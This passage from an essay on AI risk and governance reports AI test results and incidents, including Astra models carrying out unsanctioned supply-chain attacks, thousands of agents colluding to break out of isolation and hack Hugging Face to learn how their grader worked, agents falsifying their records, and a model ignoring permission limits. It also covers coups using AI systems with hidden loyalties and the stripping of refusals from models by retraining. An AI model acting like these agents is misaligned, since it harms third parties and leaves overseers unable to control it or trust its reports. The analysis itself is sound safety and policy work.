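In computer security, an AI system can do most of the work itself, so a lack of manual skill is no barrier. Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for weaknesses in software. An attacker can use a weakness immediately, while a defender has to write a fix and get everyone who runs the software to install it.

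According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown weaknesses and work out how to attack secure systems without human guidance at each step. A company could use the same ability to find weaknesses in its own software.

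AISI examined whether Astra would carry out attacks that nobody had asked for. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often three OpenAI models completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is put into software that other people rely on. Astra did so in 29.2 percent of simulated runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent. GPT-5.5 never did, though it had fewer tests. In some runs, Astra continued even after the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits.

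AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the models may have behaved differently if they recognised the simulation. The figures also combine how often a model tried to attack with how often it succeeded, so GPT-5.5 may have completed no attacks because it stayed within its limits or because it lacked the skill. The newest model was still the most dangerous under these conditions, whether it tried more often, succeeded more often, or both.

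AI agents have also found weaknesses that people then reported for repair. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to gain control of a system inside the company. By 8 July, OpenAI had changed the system and told the software's maker about the flaw. The discovery may make other users of the software safer, but the agents exploited the flaw before OpenAI reported it.

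Even a full count of weaknesses found and repaired would not show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Repairing 99 out of 100 weaknesses might prevent most ordinary crime, but a determined attacker may need only the one that remains.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The June episode was part of a larger failure. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on a set of difficult problems. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone without internet access, but many of them communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of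 those agents took part in the attack.

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed. Most agents had already got the answers by cheating, but in their messages they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

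Torres's distinction between error and intent does not fit this case well. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and the agents were not trying to damage Hugging Face for its own sake. But the agents did not break in by accident either. Several wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and continued. One agent paused for this reason, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

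OpenAI's training probably contributed. The company found that one of the training runs for the main model responsible rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during that run. It also thinks the agents' unauthorised communication developed from training that allowed agents to work together.

OpenAI could have discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face sooner. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. One of its teams had observed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company traced the attack to its own agents, which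 it had not effectively controlled for several days.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand long records. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR says the report notes wherever important information is missing. Agents had falsified small passages in about 7 percent of the records. This is a problem for automated alignment research, in which people would depend on similar records to see whether an agent had cheated.

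The incident also shows why a low rate of misbehaviour can be too high. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of them started the main message board that the others joined. If each of 30,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like this, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one would do so, but a developer who tested 1,000 agents would probably see no problem.

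OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators agreed and warned that it might be the last one. Nobody died, and the agents obtained only limited private data. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of many capable agents at once, though it is not evidence that today's systems could end humanity.

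### Persistence and permission

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside services when this could be unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

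The trade-off arises because an agent that stops at every obstacle is of little use for alignment research or anything else. But some obstacles are deliberate safeguards, and an agent that tries to get past every obstacle will eventually get past a safeguard.

Shelving the model shows that tests can find such problems before the public gets access, and that a company will sometimes act on them even when doing so hurts the company. But a decision about release doesn't control what happens inside the company. OpenAI, for example, never intended to release the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

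Another model gained unintended access to a public chatbot during training on 20 September. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, far sooner than in July, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. An alarm is useful only if somebody can stop the system before it does serious harm. After the incident, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

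### A system that follows its holder

The first condition on holding greater intelligence is therefore that nobody should use a system capable of causing a catastrophe unless it reliably follows its holder. A system that does this:

- stays within what the holder has permitted, even when that means failing the task
- reports truthfully what it has done
- stops when the holder tells it to
- does not take on goals from other systems

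GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on the first two. The agents that attacked Hugging Face failed the first and the last, and some falsified records of their own actions.

This condition comes before any question about the holder's character. If a careful and generous person controlled a system that ignored limits whenever a task was hard, her good motives would affect what she asked for but not how the system did it. Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies also depends on this condition.

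No current system meets the condition perfectly, but that need not rule out the helpful uses, because the standard can depend on how much harm a system could do. If a forecasting tool misreports its sources, people can compare its forecasts with what happens and stop using it. An agent that can attack computers by itself needs much stronger evidence that it meets the condition, as well as limits on its access that work even when it misbehaves. Chen and colleagues' agents could do useful work because they had a narrow task, a separate scoring program and small models to train.

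A developer might also argue that waiting for such evidence would let a less careful rival go first. This is a real drawback of waiting if the rival's system would obey its holder, but if it would not, racing to build another uncontrolled system does not protect anyone.

If AI systems were perfectly obedient, it would matter more who held them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody wanted them to. An obedient system would not do that, but it would carry out an attack for any holder who wanted one. Hong and colleagues removed the filters from their models for a legitimate experiment, and a holder with worse motives could do the same.

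## Control by a few

Suppose that only one company, state or small group holds an AI system, and the system does exactly what its holder intends. Terrorists could not use the system to make a virus, and its agents would not attack another company's servers to pass a test. But everyone else's safety would depend on what the holder wants, and on whether anyone could object if the holder wanted the wrong thing.

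### Singletons and decisive strategic advantages

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overpower. It could enforce only a few rules in the background and leave its citizens to pursue quite different aims, as people do in a democracy today.

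In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. A company might have such an advantage and never use it to form a singleton. States might also create a singleton by treaty, without any of them having an advantage over the rest. The difference between the two concepts matters because the benefits Bostrom expects from a singleton come from having one agency at the top, which a treaty could provide as well as a conquest could.

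In 2005 he thought humanity would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. People once lived in small bands, later in city-states and nation states, and they now have international organisations. But large political units also break up. The United Nations grew from 51 founding members in 1945 to 193 today, partly because European empires dissolved.

### What a single holder could prevent

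The simplest argument for having few holders is that fewer people could misuse the system. Suppose each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of trying to use it to destroy or dominate humanity. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 10 percent with ten holders and about 63 percent with a hundred.

A single holder would also have nobody to race against. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) warn that developers in a race may spend less on safety research, refuse to delay for testing and avoid control methods that use a lot of computing power. A company with a three-month lead would lose it by running a thorough test that takes six months. A company without competitors could finish the test, though it might still hurry to please its investors.

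One powerful actor could also impose protection worldwide. Suppose that superintelligence led to the discovery of a doomsday device that anyone could build cheaply. A treaty against it might take years to negotiate, and if even one country refused to sign, somebody could build the device there. An agency with worldwide authority could inspect every workshop much sooner. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want someone to be able to take drastic measures in time if the world would otherwise fail to prevent a catastrophe. They call this conditional stabilization. The measures might include a singleton, intensive global surveillance or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. They don't claim that such a device will exist. If it never does, the power can stay unused, but people still have to trust whoever has it.

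The figures for misuse above count all attempts, including failed ones. If there are ten holders, the other nine may be able to stop the one who tries. If they stop 95 percent of attempts, as they might with a slow grab for political power, the chance of a successful attempt is about 0.5 percent, half the risk from a single holder whom nobody can resist. If they stop only 50 percent, as they might with a deadly virus, the chance is about 5 percent. Ten holders are safer than one only if the other nine stop about 90 percent of attempts or more. The case for concentration is much stronger for weapons that nobody can defend against than for attempts to seize political power.

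Concentrating AI in one country can also replace a race between companies with a race between states. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated the risks of four scenarios, one of which is a project by the United States government to build advanced AI first and control AI development everywhere:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
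| Governments build the means to halt AI worldwide, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| United States government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by two researchers who favour a halt, so the low scores in the first row should be read with some caution. The ratings in the second row are easier to accept, because a national project would keep dangerous systems away from terrorists but give rivals more reason to fight and the winners more power to keep.

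### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler needs other people to arrest opponents, collect taxes and operate radar stations. People plotting to seize power can do without most people's support, but they need some people to act and the rest not to resist. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

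A plot that needs many people is likely to fail even if each person has only a small chance of refusing. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12 percent. If 20 copies of one AI system do the commanders' work instead, the copies will probably all obey or all refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for Forethought. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson begins with how people stage coups without AI. The paper warns that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy because AI could remove the need for human supporters, and it describes three ways of doing this.

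A head of state could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law. Each replacement might save money and look harmless. But once AI systems do enough of the work, the remaining people can no longer stop the leader by refusing to cooperate.

**Hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI company could have its systems trained to secretly serve him while behaving normally in tests. An army might buy thousands of robots that run on such a system and use them for years before they turned against the government. If AI systems were designing their successors by then, they could pass the loyalty on.

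A few people in a company or government could keep the best AI systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and planning. With thousands of copies of these systems working for them, they might win contracts, discredit opponents and gain positions of trust long before they did anything openly illegal.

These routes show that it is not enough for a system to reliably follow its holder. An army's robots would meet that requirement by obeying every order from a president who had cancelled an election. The requirement therefore has to include limits that the holder cannot remove alone. For a military system, the holder should be the lawful office rather than the person occupying it.

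### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and enforce this rule against their own executives as well as their customers. They also recommend that auditors examine systems for hidden loyalties. They say developers should share their best systems with several parties, so that a legislature or a court has AI capabilities similar to those of the executive branch. Governments, they argue, should adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

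Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of selling a secretly disloyal system. Using three independent suppliers instead of one raises the chance that some of the army is disloyal to about 14 percent, but lowers the chance that all of it is to about 1 in 8,000. This is safer if the loyal part can stop the rest, but more dangerous if a few disloyal machines could launch a missile by themselves.

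A rule against helping with coups also needs somebody to decide what a coup is. After a disputed election, each side may accuse the other of seizing power. An AI system that picked a winner and fought for it would be choosing the government. Standing aside and reporting what it has been asked to do would be safer, although an army that stands aside may let the coup succeed.

One objection to this scenario is that armies adopt new equipment slowly, and many countries may insist that people keep control of weapons. These are good reasons to doubt that a robot army will replace soldiers soon, but they are weaker if a war breaks out and the side that removes human decisions fights faster. Another objection is that rivals may have systems nearly as good as the plotters'. That would reduce the advantage of exclusive access, but not the advantage of having a workforce already in place and loyal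 to one person.

Engineers who planted a hidden loyalty would also have to keep it from their colleagues. With thousands of people working on a system, somebody might well notice or talk. This protection weakens as AI does more of the programming and the remaining employees read less of the code.

A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI with enough power to take over a country, and an AI with aims of its own might keep that power. This objection questions whether the AI would work as intended, but it is not very reassuring, because a coup that failed this way would leave the AI in charge.

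No one has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so any estimate of its probability is a guess. The argument about cooperation is still convincing. It requires only machines that can do the jobs of the people who might otherwise refuse, not superhuman intelligence.

### When one group's rule cannot be reversed

Dictatorships have usually ended, because dictators die, their allies desert them, their subjects rebel or foreign armies invade. If a regime has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 200 years is about 1 in 29,000. If technology lowered the yearly chance of ending to 0.01 percent, the regime would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

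Several technologies could make a regime less likely to fall. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let one survive without the support of the public or of other powerful people. A ruler might live much longer, or leave instructions to an AI system that never changed its aims. If the regime governed the whole world, there would be no foreign army to remove it. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can reverse.

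Lock-in can be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. Humanity could permanently lose most of its potential in a world of comfortable prisoners, or in a kinder world whose rulers had locked in a serious moral mistake. If the governments of 1700 could have made their laws permanent, slavery would still be legal. People today may be making mistakes of similar size. For example, AI systems might one day be able to suffer, and a ruler certain that they could not might create billions of them in misery.

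The loss would be smaller if the holder were even slightly generous. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its present size, or about six doublings, 5 percent of its output could pay everyone on Earth 40,000 dollars a year. At that level of wealth, how generous the holder is matters less than whether the holder is generous at all. They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity. The income would prevent poverty, but it would not give the recipients power to change the rules, and the ruler could stop paying it.

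Some permanence is desirable. If anyone could build a doomsday device at home, a ban would have to last as long as people knew how to build one. But such a ban would not require permanent rulers, or permanent laws about religion and property. The danger increases with the number of decisions that later generations can't revisit.

Many past rulers fell because they lost their supporters, and none had machines that could replace those supporters. A regime with such machines might last that long, although past rulers' claims that their own regimes would are a reason for doubt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, likewise expect that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Nobody can test this in advance, and a wrong guess would be very hard to undo.

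### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Whoever holds greater intelligence can have good aims and still be wrong. Between 1958 and 1962, Chinese officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones because the leadership punished bad news. The state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

Bostrom lists several ways in which having many states limits such failures. Other countries may overtake or invade a badly run one. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and reformers can point to neighbours who are doing better. After 1978, for example, China's leaders borrowed methods that had worked in Japan and Singapore, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to borrow from.

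An honest AI adviser would reduce this danger, since it would report the true size of the harvest. It might also warn the holder about consequences no human adviser had foreseen. But the holder would still decide which questions to ask and which warnings to accept. If the holder's values were mistaken, an obedient adviser could make the resulting policy more effective without questioning it.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep different societies within it, so that some could try what others had rejected. That would preserve much of the benefit of having neighbours if the societies could differ and their people could move between them. The ruler would also have to tolerate a society whose success embarrassed him, which is hard to guarantee when nobody can make him.

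### Theft of what was concentrated

Concentrating a capability makes it easier to guard but more attractive to steal. One site with ten guards is harder to break into than ten companies with one guard each, but a thief who gets into the single site takes everything important. Nobody else would have a comparable system with which to resist the thief.

An AI model is particularly hard to guard because it is a file. A thief can copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, and leave the original in place, so the theft is harder to notice than the loss of a warhead. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, described security at even the largest Western AI laboratories as "shockingly lax".

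Somebody could also steal control of the system without copying it. If a country's robots obey anyone with the president's credentials, stealing those credentials could be enough to take over the country. Anyone planning for sole control therefore has to consider the worst person who might gain control of the system, as well as the person who controls it now.

### Sabotage between rivals

A state that tries to gain sole control may provoke an attack before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that its rivals would have two reasons to stop it. The state might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would let it ignore its rivals' nuclear weapons. For example, sensors that revealed every submarine or a missile shield that stopped every warhead could take away a rival's ability to strike back.

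Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would watch one another's AI projects. If one state came close to dominance, a rival could secretly interfere with the training of its AI, and could physically attack the data centre if that failed. Each state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in roughly this position.

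The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear missiles because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would attack first, to stop a rival gaining an advantage rather than to punish its use. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states say clearly what they would do at each stage of a crisis, make their data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

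The commentary in AI Frontiers objects that states could not see enough for this to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less equipment than its American competitors. Progress could also come faster than a government could confirm it, and research may be spread across many sites. Spying could make matters worse, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

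A state could lose its independence by missing a rival's dangerous project, or start a war by attacking a harmless one. Suppose that a rival runs 50 large AI projects and that one is a real bid for dominance. If analysts detect a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless one 10 percent of the time, they will suspect about five harmless projects, and about 84 percent of their alarms will be false. Each side knows that the other may strike on a false alarm, so it has a reason to strike first.

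AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics, argues that superintelligence would give states reasons for conflict with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the proposal creates the danger, but it does not show that the threats would keep the peace. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts that they would.

*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, notes that any such deterrence assumes rivals can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and that doing so would prevent the dangerous system. Barnett and Scher think this may hold while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that it could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage development, a combination few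 security departments could achieve.

The claim that rivals would want to stop a bid for sole control is much more convincing than the claim that their threats would produce a stable peace. Either way, the years before one state has a decisive advantage would be dangerous. A state could reduce the danger by letting rivals inspect its projects so they don't have to guess. But it would have to give up some of the secrecy that sole control depends on.

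### Bostrom's common good principle

A holder might try to calm these fears by promising not to use the advantage selfishly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all humanity and serve widely shared ethical ideals.

One reason for the principle is fairness. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she faces the danger along with everyone else, so she should get a share of the benefits if it goes well.

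Self-interest supports the principle too, at least early on, while nobody knows who will build the first superintelligence. If ten companies each have a 10 percent chance of winning an enormous fortune, most of their owners would gain from agreeing to share it, since the first billion dollars changes a person's life far more than the hundredth. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power, since most people would prefer guaranteed power over their own life to a 10 percent chance of power over ten people's lives.

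But these reasons weaken once somebody has won. The winner no longer needs insurance against losing. A company normally keeps its contracts because a court can order it to pay and the state can seize its property if it refuses. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the court, and the other parties would have nothing left to threaten it with.

The principle is also vague. A ruler could claim that anything he did was for the common good, and might believe it. The promise would have to specify terms that others could check, such as who receives what share of the income or which uses are forbidden.

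Public approval is a weaker check than it seems. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader", an AI system able to talk almost any person or group into almost anything. A holder with such a system could break the promise and then persuade people to consent to the breach. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent should perhaps count only if people have capable AI advisers of their own. Those advisers would have to come from someone other than the holder.

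So the promise is binding only if other people can enforce it after the holder has succeeded. They need that power before the holder's advantage is decisive, because afterwards the holder could refuse to grant it. For example, several independent bodies might each hold a key to the system, so that it could not run without most of them. A promise to distribute the keys later would be no more enforceable than the original promise.

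### Others who can inspect, stop and replace the holder

The condition on any holder of a decisive capability is that others can do three things without the holder's permission:

- inspect the system, including its abilities, its training and what people use it for
- stop a particular use, or the whole system, quickly enough to prevent serious harm
- replace the holder with somebody else

The powers to inspect the system, stop it, and replace its holder are each of little use without the others. Inspectors who cannot stop the system can only report a catastrophe, and people who can stop it need inspection to know when they should. If nobody can replace the holder, that person can retry a bad project after it is stopped, or everyone else must choose between living under that person and losing the system's benefits.

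A written right to replace the holder may not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within a week after most employees threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to replace him, but the company could not work without its staff. An AI workforce would not threaten to leave, but if it took its orders from the chief executive, the board's position might be worse.

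The inspectors also need to be independent of the holder and of one another. Suppose each of five inspectors has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, and a dangerous use needs the approval of three. If these chances are independent, the chance that three or more are corrupt is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single inspector. If one president appoints all five, the chance could be close to 10 percent again.

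Accountability has drawbacks. Inspectors can leak secrets, which makes theft easier. A body that can stop the system could demand favours in return for letting it run. Overseers may also be too slow, and Bostrom and colleagues want governance of superintelligence to be fast and decisive. One way to reconcile accountability with speed is to make it easier to pause the system than to expand its powers. For instance, a single overseer might be able to halt the system for two days, while a majority would have to agree before the holder could give it new powers.

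Pausing the system can be dangerous if it is protecting people, for example by searching for doomsday devices. In that case the overseers need to be able to transfer control while the system keeps working. They could practise this before anything depended on the system, by handing it to a different team on a date that the team in control did not choose.

The condition rules out unchecked control by one person, company or government, but not every singleton. A democratic world republic could have supreme authority and still remove its leaders. It would need better internal checks than any country has today, because no other country could help if those checks failed. The condition also applies to small groups with good intentions, including the team of enhanced researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. If such a team could build a safe superintelligence, its members would soon know more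 about the system than their supervisors, who would need capable experts and AI systems that did not answer to the team.

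## Access for many

A legislature or court can restrain the holder of a powerful AI system only if it has comparable capability. One way to guarantee that is to give the capability to nearly everybody. A would-be dictator would then face millions of people with tools as good as his. But a few of those people would want to bring down industrial society, as Ted Kaczynski did, and they would have the same tools.

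### How a majority restrains the few

TsviBT's case for wide access in *HIA and X-risk part 1* starts from the claim that large moral majorities usually restrain people who break their society's rules, "sometimes for better and sometimes for worse". If everyone becomes more able, the majority gets better at restraining them, and perhaps also at working out which rules it should have.

Some of the restraint would come from argument. An AI researcher can now dismiss warnings from clever outsiders by saying that they don't understand the technology. TsviBT thinks this would be harder if a great many people clearly understood it better than the researcher did, and nearly all of them thought AGI too dangerous to build. Millions of gifted people curing diseases would also weaken the main argument for building AGI, which is that it would bring such benefits.

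In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT assumes that human amplification will be open to anyone who wants it. He thinks a programme for morally good people only, like the first stage of Gordon and Ragonese's plan, would be largely unworkable and ethically dubious. Inventors need not share a method immediately, but withholding it for long would cause justifiable conflict. Parents already use embryo tests to avoid disease, which gives the public a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early stage is over. TsviBT also assumes open access because amplification for a chosen few is easier to defend, so his argument is stronger if it holds when everyone has access.

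Most of these reasons concern families and children, so they apply poorly to AI. For example, a government that restricts an AI model for designing viruses does not interfere with anyone's decision to have a child.

Wide access would also let more people look for dangers. If each expert who examines a design has a 1 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw, independently of the others, a hundred experts have a 63 percent chance of finding it, and five hundred have a 99 percent chance. A population would also be hard to dominate if everyone in it had a capable AI adviser that did not answer to the ruler.

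All of this restraint takes time, and a majority would not have time to stop a newly released virus. Even slower offenders sometimes escape. TsviBT mentions tax evasion and media piracy, where rule-breakers have evaded the authorities, and he worries that AI researchers with amplified abilities might do the same.

### The arithmetic of many holders

If each of n holders independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

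1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of a million holders has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a virus in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 percent. As with the experts looking for a flaw, many small chances add up. But an expert who finds the flaw still has to persuade somebody to fix it, while a holder can release a virus without anyone's agreement.

We can judge how trustworthy the holders would have to be by comparing them with a single holder who has a 5 percent chance of misusing the capability in a year.

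| Number of holders | Chance for each that gives a total of about 5 percent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 (0.005 percent) |
| 1 million | 1 in 20 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 20 billion |

A thousand holders are therefore about as safe as one if each is a thousand times less likely to misuse the capability. That is possible, since a single holder with absolute power might face unusual temptation. No test of character could confirm the rate required of each of a billion holders, which is so low that if everyone alive today held the capability for a year, there would probably be no misuse. A total risk of 5 percent a year is not safe either, because it comes to 40 percent over ten years.

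A supporter of sharing can reply that p is not fixed. It includes the chance that everyone else fails to stop the attempt, and more holders means more people to stop it. As the earlier comparison showed, ten holders are safer than a single unchecked holder if the others stop at least about 90 percent of attempts. By the same reasoning, a thousand holders would have to stop 99.9 percent and a million 99.9999 percent. They could conceivably stop that share of coup attempts, but hardly that share of attacks with a virus.

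The formula also assumes independence, meaning that one holder's behaviour is unrelated to another's. But holders live through the same wars and crises, and many may use copies of the same AI model with the same faults. Suppose a million holders are completely safe in 99 years out of 100, but each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the hundredth. Each holder's average yearly chance is still one in a million. Yet disaster is nearly certain in the bad year and impossible in the others, so the average yearly chance of disaster is 1 percent, instead of the 63 percent the formula gives. The formula can therefore greatly overstate the danger when one attack is enough, though it may understate the danger when ruin takes hundreds of attacks, because attackers copy one another.

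Holders also differ in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. If 999,000 of the million would never cause one and each of the other thousand has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is again 63 percent. Screening would greatly reduce the risk if anyone could identify the thousand.

### Recipes for ruin

The formula assumes that a single holder can already cause the catastrophe, which is false for most holders of most technologies. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) considers whether science is slowly changing this by "democratizing Armageddon". A deeper understanding of nature gives ordinary people more power to help and to harm. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people, which was appalling but did not threaten humanity. Nielsen wonders how many people someone like him could kill with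 the technology of later decades.

Nielsen calls the extreme case a recipe for ruin: cheap, simple instructions that one person or a small group, with ordinary education and resources, could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one, but he expects researchers to find one eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and much sooner with superintelligence. He admits that this is partly an intuition, more common among physicists and chemists than among economists. Some recipes would work only in certain conditions. For example, a virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. Others might be dominant, meaning that almost no defence would work against them.

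In a 2025 talk on why experts disagree about superintelligence, Nielsen gives two candidates: a simple nuclear bomb and mirror bacteria. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed one way to make a bomb was so simple that he refused to describe it, though a builder would still need nuclear material that is hard to get. Mirror bacteria would be copies of ordinary bacteria with every molecule replaced by its mirror image, and some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them. Several of the researchers working towards mirror life have publicly given it up, which was possible because there were few of them and would have been much harder to arrange among a million.

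Over the past few centuries, however, individual power has grown enormously while people have become less violent and much safer. Nielsen attributes this to better cooperation, more empathy and stronger institutions. The trend is evidence for TsviBT's majority, but violence has only fallen on average, and one violent person with a recipe for ruin would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Who gains the intelligence, and how soon they can use it, seems to matter more than Nielsen allows. He doubts that making people more intelligent would help, because he thinks the danger depends on how much power understanding confers, whether it is in a brain or a computer. But genetic amplification would give ability to children whose aims nobody knows yet, and they would need decades to use it. Anyone can get expertise from an AI model the same day, including someone who already wants to kill. Aum Shinrikyo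 had more than 10,000 recruits and, according to a historian Nielsen cites, enough sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks had limited success. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence Aum lacked.

Refusals built into a model are weak protection once people can download and retrain it. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open-weight model to be far more helpful with pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars.

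### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's recipes are a version of an idea in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck, because people can't put a ball back.

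His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government that learned of this might close its physics departments, but students would guess why, and scientists abroad would discover the secret themselves. It might confiscate the glass, but shards would remain for years. People would keep destroying cities until a very harsh state or a general collapse stopped them. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

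Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
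- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential risk. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure the hypothesis is false.

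Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. The right-hand column below is an inference about sharing, which he does not discuss in these terms.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Likely effect of more holders |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mass destruction | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Much greater danger |
| A strong incentive to strike first | Nuclear forces that a surprise attack could wipe out | Greater danger, since each holder has more rivals to fear |
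| Small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Greater danger if everyone gains by joining in |
| A hidden accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More experiments, but also more people checking the calculations |

He considers four remedies. Halting all technological development would be close to impossible, and would itself be an existential catastrophe if it lasted. Improving people's motives would help less than one might expect. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. If the number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the supply of attackers prevents disaster in only about 7.5 percent of cases. The other two remedies are extremely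 effective policing, to stop people before they act, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

### Watching everyone

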